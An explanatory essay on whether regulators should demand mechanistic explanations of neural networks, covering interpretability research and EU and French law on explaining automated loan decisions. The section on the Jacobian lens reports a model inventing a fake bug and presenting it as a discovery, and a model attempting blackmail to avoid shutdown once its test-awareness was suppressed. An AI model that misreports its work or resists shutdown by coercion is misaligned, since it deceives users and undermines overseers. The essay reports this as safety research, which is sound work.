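# Whether regulators should require mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour

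## What a requirement to explain a neural network would ask for

Neural networks are the computer programs behind chatbots, image recognition and a growing share of decisions about credit, jobs and medical care. Their developers can measure how well a network does on the cases they try, but they usually cannot say how it arrives at its answers. Some people want an *explanation mandate*, a law requiring a company to explain what the internal parts of a network do before selling or using it. Others prefer a *product-safety approach*, like the one used for drugs, aircraft and cars. The maker would have to test the product, document its design and monitor it in use, but nobody would have to understand the mechanism. The two sides often misunderstand each other, largely because "explain" can mean at least four things.

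### How a network scores a loan

Take an invented lender that uses a network to score loan applications. Each application enters the network as a list of numbers (income, existing debts, years in the current job, missed payments and so on), say 20 in all. These pass through layers of small calculating units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, a constant b and a function f, the unit computes

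a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's *activation*, and it becomes an input to the units in the next layer. The last unit produces the score, a number between 0 and 1 that the lender reads as the chance that the applicant will repay. The weights are the same for every applicant, but the activations differ.

The developers start with random weights, and a program then adjusts them in a process called *training*, so nobody picks them by hand. The program feeds the network past applications whose outcomes the lender already knows and measures how far each score is from what happened. It then uses backpropagation, the standard algorithm for this, to work out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have made the error smaller. It adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process many thousands of times.

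*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) lists the choices developers usually make: how many layers the network has, how many units are in each, how the units connect, which function they apply, what counts as error, and which learning algorithm adjusts the network. Training determines everything else. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result.

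With two middle layers of 100 units each, the lender's scorer has 12,100 weights, which is tiny compared with the billions in large networks. The lender's engineers could print out every weight, but the weights have no labels, and the printout wouldn't include a line saying that missed payments count against the applicant. The engineers also can't assume that the network uses the same considerations as a loan officer. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A loan scorer could similarly rely on an accidental pattern in the lender's records and still perform very well on old applications.

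People use "black box" for two kinds of system, a distinction that Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, take from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. A company may keep a system secret although its own engineers understand it, or the system may be too complex for any human to comprehend. A legislature can end the secrecy by ordering the company to open its files, but that won't make an overly complex system understandable, because the files don't contain an explanation of how it works.

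### Four things "explain it" could mean

Suppose the network gives an applicant a low score, the lender refuses the loan, and a regulator tells the lender to explain. The lender could hand over any of four quite different documents.

The most ambitious kind would be a *mechanistic explanation*, an account of which internal parts of the network compute what and how they combine to produce a behaviour. For a network that scores loan applicants, the account might be that one group of units becomes active when debts are high relative to income, another tracks recent missed payments, and a unit in the next layer sharply lowers the score only when both groups are active. Researchers describe such mechanisms in terms of "features" and "circuits". Such an account covers every applicant, including kinds the lender has never met. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of this work as explaining how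 a model solved a general class of problems, whereas older methods were used to explain why it made one particular decision.

Those older methods give a *post-hoc explanation*, which estimates after the fact which inputs influenced an output but doesn't describe the computation inside. One popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the refused application, records how the score changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The lender gets a ranking of inputs, perhaps with missed payments first and debts second. A counterfactual method looks for a change that would have reversed the outcome, such as £3,000 less debt. Kästner and Crook grant that both are useful. LIME has helped people judge which of two systems is better, and a refused applicant can use a counterfactual to see what to change. But they object that neither method shows how the network turns inputs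 into outputs, or lets anyone predict what it will do in new circumstances. LIME's weighted sum is also only a model of the network, and Sokol and Flach warn that explanations of this type can misdescribe the system.

A *statement of reasons* is an account of the main factors behind one decision, which the decision-maker gives to the person it affects. For example, a lender might write, "We declined your application because of two missed payments in the past year and your current level of debt." The lender might use a post-hoc method to write this, but its purpose is to help the applicant decide whether to contest the refusal, which doesn't require a description of the network's weights. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) uses "explanation" in this legal sense when it argues that AI systems are not indecipherable black boxes, and that society can, and sometimes should, demand explanations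 from them. This argument can hold even if nobody understands the mechanism.

Finally, the lender could supply *documentation* of its data and design: where the past applications came from, which years they cover, who is missing from them, what choices the developers made and how the scorer performed in tests. The lender can write all of this today, because it consists of human decisions and measurements. It can show a regulator where to expect problems, for example if the records contain hardly any applicants under 25. But it won't show how the network reached this particular refusal. *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made the same point about source code: experts who can read the code may still not learn why the system decided as it did.

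People can easily mistake one of these for another. A lender that sends accurate refusal letters has "explained" its loan scorer's decisions, and a member of the public could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that somebody at the lender understands the network. Kästner and Crook note that laypeople's trust in technology often rests on the belief that someone has a deep understanding of the system.

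### Three kinds of rule

What a regulator does with any of these documents depends on the sort of rule it writes.

A *performance standard* sets the result a product must achieve and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. For the loan scorer, it might require that at least 85% of applicants with a score above 0.9 repay, and that error rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points.

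A *rule on design or process* requires the maker to build the product in a certain way or to take certain steps during development. The lender might have to use a formula short enough to fit on a page, or have a separate team test the scorer before release.

A *duty to disclose* requires the maker to share certain information with others. The think tank Doteveryone proposed to the Lords committee that organisations should declare where and how they use AI, much as they put up notices about CCTV.

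An explanation mandate regulates design as well as disclosure, because a company must provide the explanation before it can sell or use the system. A company that cannot explain its large network has to wait until it can, or build something simpler. Much of the opposition is to this side effect. The product-safety approach isn't a pure performance standard either, since it adds process rules and a good deal of compulsory paperwork to the tests, but it doesn't require companies to explain the mechanism.

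### The two positions in 2018

Both positions appear in *AI in the UK*, which came out in April 2018. The committee itself held that nobody should deploy an AI system that could have a substantial impact on an individual's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". It accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks for particular purposes where they could not yet provide such explanations. Loan scoring would probably be one of those purposes, since witnesses gave personal loans as an example of a field that needs a high degree of intelligibility. In some safety-critical settings, the committee also wanted regulators to have the power to insist on more transparent kinds of AI, even if these were somewhat less accurate.

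This often demands less than a mechanistic explanation, though. The committee separated "technical transparency", which lets experts see how a system fits together, from "explainability", meaning that a system can set out the information and logic behind its decisions. It thought full technical transparency was difficult and perhaps impossible for some systems, and that explainability was more useful to citizens in most cases. It did not define "full and satisfactory", and its example shows why that is difficult. An investigator who asks why a self-driving car crashed wants a far more detailed answer than an owner who asks why it took a certain route. The committee left the specifics to guidance from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new government body, and to standards that each industry would agree on.

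The rival view came from seven academics at the University of Edinburgh. They regarded decisions by deep learning as "completely unintelligible", and concluded that the state should license critical AI systems only if they pass a set of standardised tests, "irrespective of the mechanism used by the AI component". The committee also accepted that nobody could yet explain deep networks thoroughly, but it inferred that some uses should wait.

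Other witnesses gave more reasons for the second conclusion. Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia pointed out that people already rely on systems too complex for anyone to understand as a whole, and that engineers manage this by breaking them into parts and testing each part. Several witnesses thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers, whose reasoning can be just as hard to understand. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist known for his work on backpropagation, also opposed compulsory explanations in 2018 and wanted regulators to judge systems by their performance. Another argument against requiring explanations is that a large network may contain no short set of rules to report.

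### Four tests for any requirement

Neither position is specific enough to enact as it stands. A concrete proposal from either camp has to get past four questions.

A legal requirement to explain a neural network is hard to draft, partly because the vocabulary is imprecise. Sokol and Flach list 17 terms, from "explainability" and "transparency" to "justification" and "sensemaking", that researchers often use interchangeably and without precise definitions. Statutes are also vague. According to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), they often impose explainability as a principle and leave the form and level of detail open. Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law, told the Lords committee that any such law must at least specify whether it requires an explanation before anyone uses the system, or only the means to discover one afterwards by testing it in the same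 circumstances. Performance standards are easier to draft because they can contain a number, but someone still has to choose the number and decide whether a borrower who is three months late counts as repaying.

Whether a second party can check an explanation depends on its access to the network. If the lender submits forty pages on what its network's units do, the regulator needs to know the explanation's *faithfulness*, the degree to which it matches the computation the network performs. A fluent and plausible account can be wrong. An auditor with access to the weights and activations could switch off the units that supposedly track missed payments and see whether the scores move as the explanation predicts. An applicant with only a refusal letter can't run this test. A performance standard is easier to check, because the regulator can run the scorer on applications the lender has never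 seen, although this only covers the kinds of applicant the regulator thought to include.

The case for requiring mechanistic explanations is most attractive when the goal is to predict behaviour. Even the toy scorer has too many possible applications to test them all. If each of its 20 inputs could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ applications, and a computer that tried a million per second would need about three million years. Sokol and Flach use a light switch to illustrate what deeper understanding could add. Knowing that the switch turns on the bulb is enough to operate it, but knowing that it closes an electrical circuit also helps someone reason about other circuits. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

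Kästner and Crook give the real example of CLIP, an image-recognition network that would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not made this error foreseeable, and a post-hoc method that highlighted the label would not have explained why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers who examined the network's internal workings found units that respond to both pictures and written text, which made the error easy to explain and predict. This finding explains one quirk of one network and falls far short of explaining the whole network. Sharkey and colleagues, who advocate mechanistic interpretability, say the field still needs considerable progress to meet most of its goals.

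*Accountability of AI Under the Law* lists three fears about compulsory explanation: that the engineering burden would stifle innovation, that companies would have to reveal trade secrets, and that systems would become less accurate. The last fear may be exaggerated. Sokol and Flach think many engineers wrongly treat explainability and predictive performance as inherently incompatible. Kästner and Crook concede, however, that mechanistic work may take considerably more time and labour than post-hoc methods.

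*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* makes an economic argument for regulation. Companies that sell and buy AI systems often ignore the costs of harms such as hidden discrimination, so without a rule they will supply too little explanation. The paper says that how much more the law should require depends on the costs and benefits in each context. Reed told the Lords committee that he would tolerate a lack of advance explanation where society gains a lot and money can compensate for any loss, but would insist on transparency where fundamental rights are at risk.

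A loan refusal falls between those two cases. If the only scoring model the lender can explain predicts repayment less accurately than one it can't, some people who would have repaid will not get loans. The regulator has to weigh the harm to them against the benefit to people whose unjust refusals an explanation would have revealed.

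## How researchers explain what parts of a network do

One of the best-known mechanistic explanations of a language model covers a single behaviour of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model usually continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated which parts of the model produce that answer, and how. They called the task *indirect object identification*, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". This is about as easy a case as a developer could expect to face if regulators required mechanistic explanations.

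A language model reads text as a series of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the *logit*, for how likely it is to come next. GPT-2 small has 12 layers between the text and the scores. Each layer has 12 *attention heads*, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and an *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which consists of units like the ones in the loan scorer and works on each position separately.

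### Choosing a behaviour and spoiling the input

Researchers first need a behaviour they can measure. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For each sentence they subtracted the logit of the wrong name (such as John) from the logit of the right one (such as Mary). This *logit difference* averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The choice of measure affects the score. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model gets only 79.7% on the task, probably because the right name then has to beat every other token, not just the wrong name.

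Researchers also need a version of the sentence without the crucial information, so they use three different names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats, so nothing singles out one name as the answer.

### Swapping activity between runs

Next, the researchers run the model on both sentences and record the output of every head. They then run the original sentence again, replacing one head's output with its output from the spoiled sentence. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, the head was carrying information that the model needed. This is called *activation patching*. Wang and colleagues used a refinement, *path patching*, which changes only what a head sends along chosen routes, to separate the head's direct effect on the answer from its effects through other heads.

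The score for a head h is the drop in the logit difference:

E(h) = D − D(h)

Here D is the logit difference in the undisturbed run, and D(h) is the difference after the replacement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mary's logit is 15.0 and John's is 11.5, so D = 3.5. The ratio of the two probabilities is e^D, so Mary is about 33 times as likely as John. If replacing one head's output changes the logits to 13.8 and 11.8, then D(h) = 2.0, Mary is only about 7 times as likely, and the head scores 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5. If replacing a second head raises the difference to 4.3, that head scores −0.8, so its original output reduced the lead of the right answer, Mary. A third head that scores 0.01 can probably be ignored. The researchers average these scores over many sentences and keep the heads with large effects in either direction.

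In GPT-2 small, only a few heads near the end had a large direct effect. Three raised Mary's lead and two lowered it. We can't tell what a head does from its score, so Wang and colleagues examined the three helpful heads separately. These heads drew mostly on the position of the correct name. When the researchers checked what the heads would output for other names, each head's top five candidates included the name it was given more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads Name Mover Heads.

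They then worked backwards, using the same scores to find which earlier heads steer the name movers, and which heads feed those. In their account, early heads detect that John has appeared before, later heads use this signal to turn the name movers away from John, and the name movers copy the remaining name. It would have been hard to guess that the signal about John depends mostly on where his name first appeared in the sentence, and less on which name it was.

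### Removing everything else

The finished *circuit* contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. To check it, Wang and colleagues switched off all the other heads by replacing each one's output with its average on the spoiled sentences, then ran the task again. They used averages rather than zeros because later parts of the network may rely on the usual level of activity. The circuit alone produced a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the performance.

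Wang and colleagues call the 87% figure a measure of faithfulness, but it only compares how well the circuit and the full model perform the task. It doesn't show that they have explained 87% of the model's behaviour, because the two could perform equally well by different routes. When they switched off all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by just 5%, because other heads began to do the same job. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A simpler circuit, without the backups or the two heads that lower Mary's lead, scored within 0.1 of the full model. The less complete explanation therefore did better on this test, and a regulator who used the test as a pass mark would have favoured it over the more complete one.

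Wang and colleagues added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the researchers picked heads at random or removed one whole class. But when a search program looked for the most damaging combination, the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, almost as large as the original effect. So the 26 heads don't include everything the model uses for this task. The researchers also left every MLP running and did not explain what the MLPs contribute, although the model can't do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer switched off.

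Wang and colleagues still used the explanation to make a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model wrongly ranked John above Mary rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the share was 0.4%. Supporters of a mandate hope for this sort of foresight, though the researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort.

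AI systems may eventually do much of this work, but the circuit that Wang and colleagues found at Redwood Research and Berkeley is now a poor test of whether they can. A model that has read about the circuit can recite it without being able to find a new one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 fluently describes the circuit, including the numbers of its attention heads, but wrongly credits it to Anthropic.

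### Finding concepts inside the activity

Explaining a network in terms of whole heads is coarse, and using single MLP units is often worse because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. In the loan scorer, the same unit might be active for high debts and for applicants who have just moved house. Researchers attribute this partly to *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across the units.

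A network can represent three concepts with two numbers. Suppose it encodes debt as (1, 0), a recent move as (−0.5, 0.87) and missed payments as (−0.5, −0.87). If the network holds (−1, 1.74), it is representing a recent move at strength 2. You couldn't work that out from the first number alone, because missed payments at strength 2 would also make it −1. The scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once, but it makes the individual numbers nearly useless for identifying those concepts.

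A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts the original network's activity x into a long list of feature strengths f₁ to fₘ, almost all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, training makes this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The autoencoder is trained to minimise two penalties, one for rebuilding the network's activity badly and one for using many features at once. Researchers choose a number, λ, to balance the two. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept. The autoencoder doesn't name the features, so a person or another AI model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label.

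In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives examples of features from the company's research. One stood for "genres of music that express discontent", and another for hedging or hesitating. Researchers can turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic's staff amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. That is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but a list of features doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer.

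### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, takes to reach an answer. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

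The researchers built a substitute model that replaces the units of the MLPs with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they record which features are active and calculate how much each one contributes to the others and to the answer. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram with features as points and their contributions as arrows. Since the full graph is too large to read, they delete the points and arrows that contribute little and group related features by hand. For Dallas, the simplified graph has an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas", and arrows from "Texas" and "capital" that lead to "say Austin". It also has a shortcut that bypasses "Texas", so both guesses were partly right.

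A graph of the substitute model is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the Texas step played no part.

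The graph leaves out a good deal, though. The substitute doesn't reproduce Claude's activity exactly, so the researchers make up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The labels are also rough. One of the "Texas" features, for example, responds to text about the state's law and government. The researchers also copied Claude's attention patterns from the original run and treated them as fixed, so the graph can't show why the model drew on one word and not another. By contrast, Wang and colleagues explained attention heads and took the MLPs as given.

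### How far this reaches on large models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He believes even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If he is right, those 30 million are at most 3% of the total. The billion is an informal estimate, and it isn't clear how to count concepts that nobody has found. Amodei also expects a model to contain millions of circuits, but when he wrote, Anthropic had found only a small number, by hand.

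Lindsey and colleagues judged that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those successes covered a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Someone with training can often spot the key steps in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, but checking it takes longer. These figures date from March 2025 and should have improved since. They also come from the people who built the tools, working on their own company's model, so an outside auditor would probably be slower.

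Other groups have had less success with some of the same tools, and Google DeepMind's researchers cut back their work on sparse autoencoders after poor results on practical tasks. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) objects that much research still uses small models and simplified tasks, and that many studies explain only the choice of a single next token. A deployed assistant may write thousands of tokens before it does something that matters to a regulator. The paper also cites a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

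The most ambitious recent work on large models takes a cheaper route. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens* in July 2026 and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some analyses of Claude Opus 4.6. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activity there would alter the activity in the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average this over a thousand texts:

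J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at this layer)

A layer's activity is a long list of numbers, so J is a table with an entry for every pair of them. Multiplying the activity by J and then applying the model's last step gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model output, now or later. Researchers calculate J once per layer and can then use it on any text.

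In one test, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens they used to read the model's internal activity showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model was writing only about the painting. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and "soccer" appeared in the lens. When they replaced the internal activity for "soccer" with that for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

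The lens has also revealed things a safety auditor would want to know. In a coding session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug, inserted a fake one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" and then "fake" before any word about deception appeared in the model's text. Gurnee and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model said the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers suppressed the activity for words like "fake" and "fictional", it said so in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, although the original transcripts contained no sign that it would.

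The activity that researchers can name using the lens never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a layer, and usually amounts to about 25 words at a time. But when the researchers suppressed it heavily, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions that need several steps, like the Dallas one, dropped almost to zero, although the model could still classify the sentiment of a text. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic reasoning passes through this activity, and they suspect that a well-practised bad habit might not. They found little they could name in the first third of the layers. The lens also works poorly for concepts that have no one-token name, and some of its lists make no sense to anyone.

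A list of words isn't a mechanistic explanation by the definition a mandate would need. If the lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", an auditor learns that these concepts are present but not how the model relates them or which parts produced them. The researchers did find some attention heads that relay this content between positions, which is a start. Outsiders can try the lens on models with public weights, and *J-Space*, an explainer on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, works through a small reproduction. However, outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiments unless Anthropic gives them access.

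### What developers already publish

A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards now include some evidence from inside the model. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools that staff tried out while investigating the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Staff can check whether such features become active while the model does something that looks innocent.

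This evidence still plays a supporting role. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, has more than 190 pages, about five of which cover "White-box analyses of model internals". These analyses appear under the heading "Reliability of this assessment", which suggests that Anthropic uses them mainly to check its other tests. The card's opening summary bases its conclusions about alignment on an automated audit of the model's behaviour and on monitoring of its use inside the company, and doesn't mention the internal analyses.

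### What a filing could contain

Suppose the lender replaces its small scoring model with a large language model, and the regulator demands a mechanistic explanation before the end of 2026. The lender would need the language model's developer to write most of the explanation, since nearly all these methods require access to the model's weights.

The developer could pick 500 past applications and trace an attribution graph for the word "approve" or "decline" in each. At one to two hours each, this would take 500 to 1,000 hours of skilled work before any checking. If the success rate is still about a quarter, about 125 applications would have a useful graph. For those, the developer could report the main groups of features, such as missed payments or debt, and how suppressing them affected the decision. It could also list any active features for sex or ethnicity, and the words the Jacobian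 lens produced for each application. It should also report how large the error nodes were and how many applications yielded nothing readable.

If suppressing a feature for foreign surnames turned a lender's refusals into approvals, a regulator would learn from the filing about discrimination that might never appear in the refusal letters.

A clean filing would be much less informative. It would not cover the other 375 applications or any kind of applicant outside the sample, and there is no accepted way to combine 125 graphs into a general description of how the model judges loans. The developer also could not rule out that the model uses ethnicity, because there might be a relevant feature that nobody has found. Lindsey and colleagues likewise think there is a very significant chance that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety, so a failure to find problems should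 make people only slightly more confident that a model is safe. Researchers have had some success finding objectives that colleagues had deliberately planted in a model, but they knew that something was wrong with it.

The regulator would also have no standard to judge the filing against. Nobody has settled how much of a decision a graph must account for or how large the error nodes may be, and a second team might group the same features differently. Amodei, who badly wants this research to succeed, argued against requiring companies to carry out such examinations yet, partly because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". His company, Anthropic, would have to comply with any such law, so he has an interest in the matter. But the Opus 5 card doesn't suggest that Anthropic has since found an answer it would base a release decision on.

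## What the law now means by an explanation

Several laws already require companies or public bodies to explain automated decisions. Most require a statement of reasons, documentation, or both. A few words in each law determine whether the explanation must cover a network's internal workings, and a refused loan is a good test case for that wording.

Suppose the invented lender approves applications that score at least 0.70, and its network gives one applicant 0.55. She has two recent missed payments and high debts. The lender reruns her application with those facts altered:

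| Version of the application | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| As she filed it | 0.55 | Refused |
| No missed payments | 0.79 | Approved |
| Low debts | 0.81 | Approved |
| No missed payments and low debts | 0.84 | Approved |

Either problem alone would have done her little harm, but the two together sank the application.

### The logic involved

If the applicant lives in the European Union, she can start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. When a company makes a decision about her solely by automated means, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of her own case or only a general description of the system.

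The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on what counts as an explanation in February 2025, in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian operator turned a customer away because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). One Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation, but the court that had to enforce this ruling did not know what the company should hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice.

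The Court of Justice held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual, one of the post-hoc methods, and the lender's table contains three of them. The Court also held that providing an algorithm or a detailed description of every step in the process is not enough, because the customer could not understand either. A company that sent its customer only an accurate circuit diagram would therefore probably break the law.

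The judgment still requires an explanation to be accurate. Its central passage, quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, refers to "the procedure and principles actually applied", so a plausible story that the lender made up afterwards would not be enough. But the Court did not set out a method for checking whether a description is true. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An expert may therefore get to examine the information, but only what the customer had a claim to.

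The GDPR right to an explanation may not apply when a human takes a real part in the decision, such as a loan officer who genuinely weighs a credit score against other evidence. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on it, so a lender can't avoid the right by having a clerk sign the letter.

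### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many high-risk uses, including credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. The Act separates the *provider*, who develops a system, from the *deployer*, who uses it. In credit assessment, the provider might be a software firm and the deployer is the lender.

The European Commission's current text of *Article 13* requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A lender can do that without understanding the mechanism. It needs to know that a score of 0.55 means a 55% chance of repayment, how often the scorer is wrong, and for which groups it is less accurate. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only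 "where applicable".

*Article 14*, on human oversight, says that the people who supervise a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, override it, and interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". The word "available" ties the duty to tools that already exist, so a provider doesn't have to invent a way to interpret its network before selling it.

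The Act comes closest to requiring an account of a network's internals in *Annex IV*, which lists the technical documentation a provider must prepare. Point 2(b) requires "the general logic of the AI system", the developers' main decisions and the reasons for them, the objective they set for the system, and "the relevance of the different parameters". Engineers use "parameters" to mean a network's weights, and the Act uses the word that way in its separate rules on general-purpose models. On that reading, the provider of the loan scorer would have to explain the relevance of 12,100 weights, which would be close to an explanation mandate.

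That probably isn't what lawmakers meant. The phrase "general logic" suggests an overview, and it appears in a list of design specifications, among things that developers decide and can write down. A provider could plausibly comply by stating that payment history and debt influence the score most. But the wording is loose enough that researchers have tried drafting Annex IV statements from circuits. Point 2(c) requires an account of how "software components" feed into each other. That term covers the modules that programmers wrote, and it would be a strange name for groups of units that formed in training. Point 2(e) again concerns outputs, asking for an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret them.

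Supporters of the product-safety approach would like much of the rest of Annex IV. The annex requires signed and dated test reports, accuracy figures for particular groups, a description of foreseeable risks and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. For credit scoring, the provider normally checks its own compliance, so no outsider has to read the file before launch. Smaller firms can use a simplified form. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the 2026 amendments extended this option to companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million.

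The applicant never sees this file, but she can turn to *Article 86*, which entitles people to receive from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 covers any decision that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, whether or not a human was involved, so it fills the gap where a loan officer weighs the score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the commentary site AlgoSoc questioned what it adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To do that, the applicant needs the main elements of the decision, and a description of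 the network's units would be of little use.

### When the European duties begin

Most of these rules are not yet in force for lenders. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed delays in appointing national authorities and in writing the technical standards that would turn phrases like "sufficiently transparent" into something a company can check. The standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development when Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published guidance in December 2025.

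The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. A lender could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that the right to an explanation does not apply before then.

If the lender puts its scorer into service before 2 December 2027, the Act will cover it only once its design changes significantly. A lender could therefore launch an unexplained network in November 2027 and keep using it for years. Systems for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

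### A stricter rule for French officials

French law goes further, but only for public bodies. According to AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, a public body that uses an algorithm to reach a decision must say so and must release the rules defining the algorithm on request. In 2018, a group of senators challenged a bill that adapted French law to the GDPR and allowed officials to make more decisions by algorithm alone.

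The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld this part of the bill on strict conditions. The official in charge must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. The court therefore concluded that an administration may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the official's control and validation. If secrecy prevents the administration from disclosing how an algorithm works, the algorithm can't be the sole basis of a decision either.

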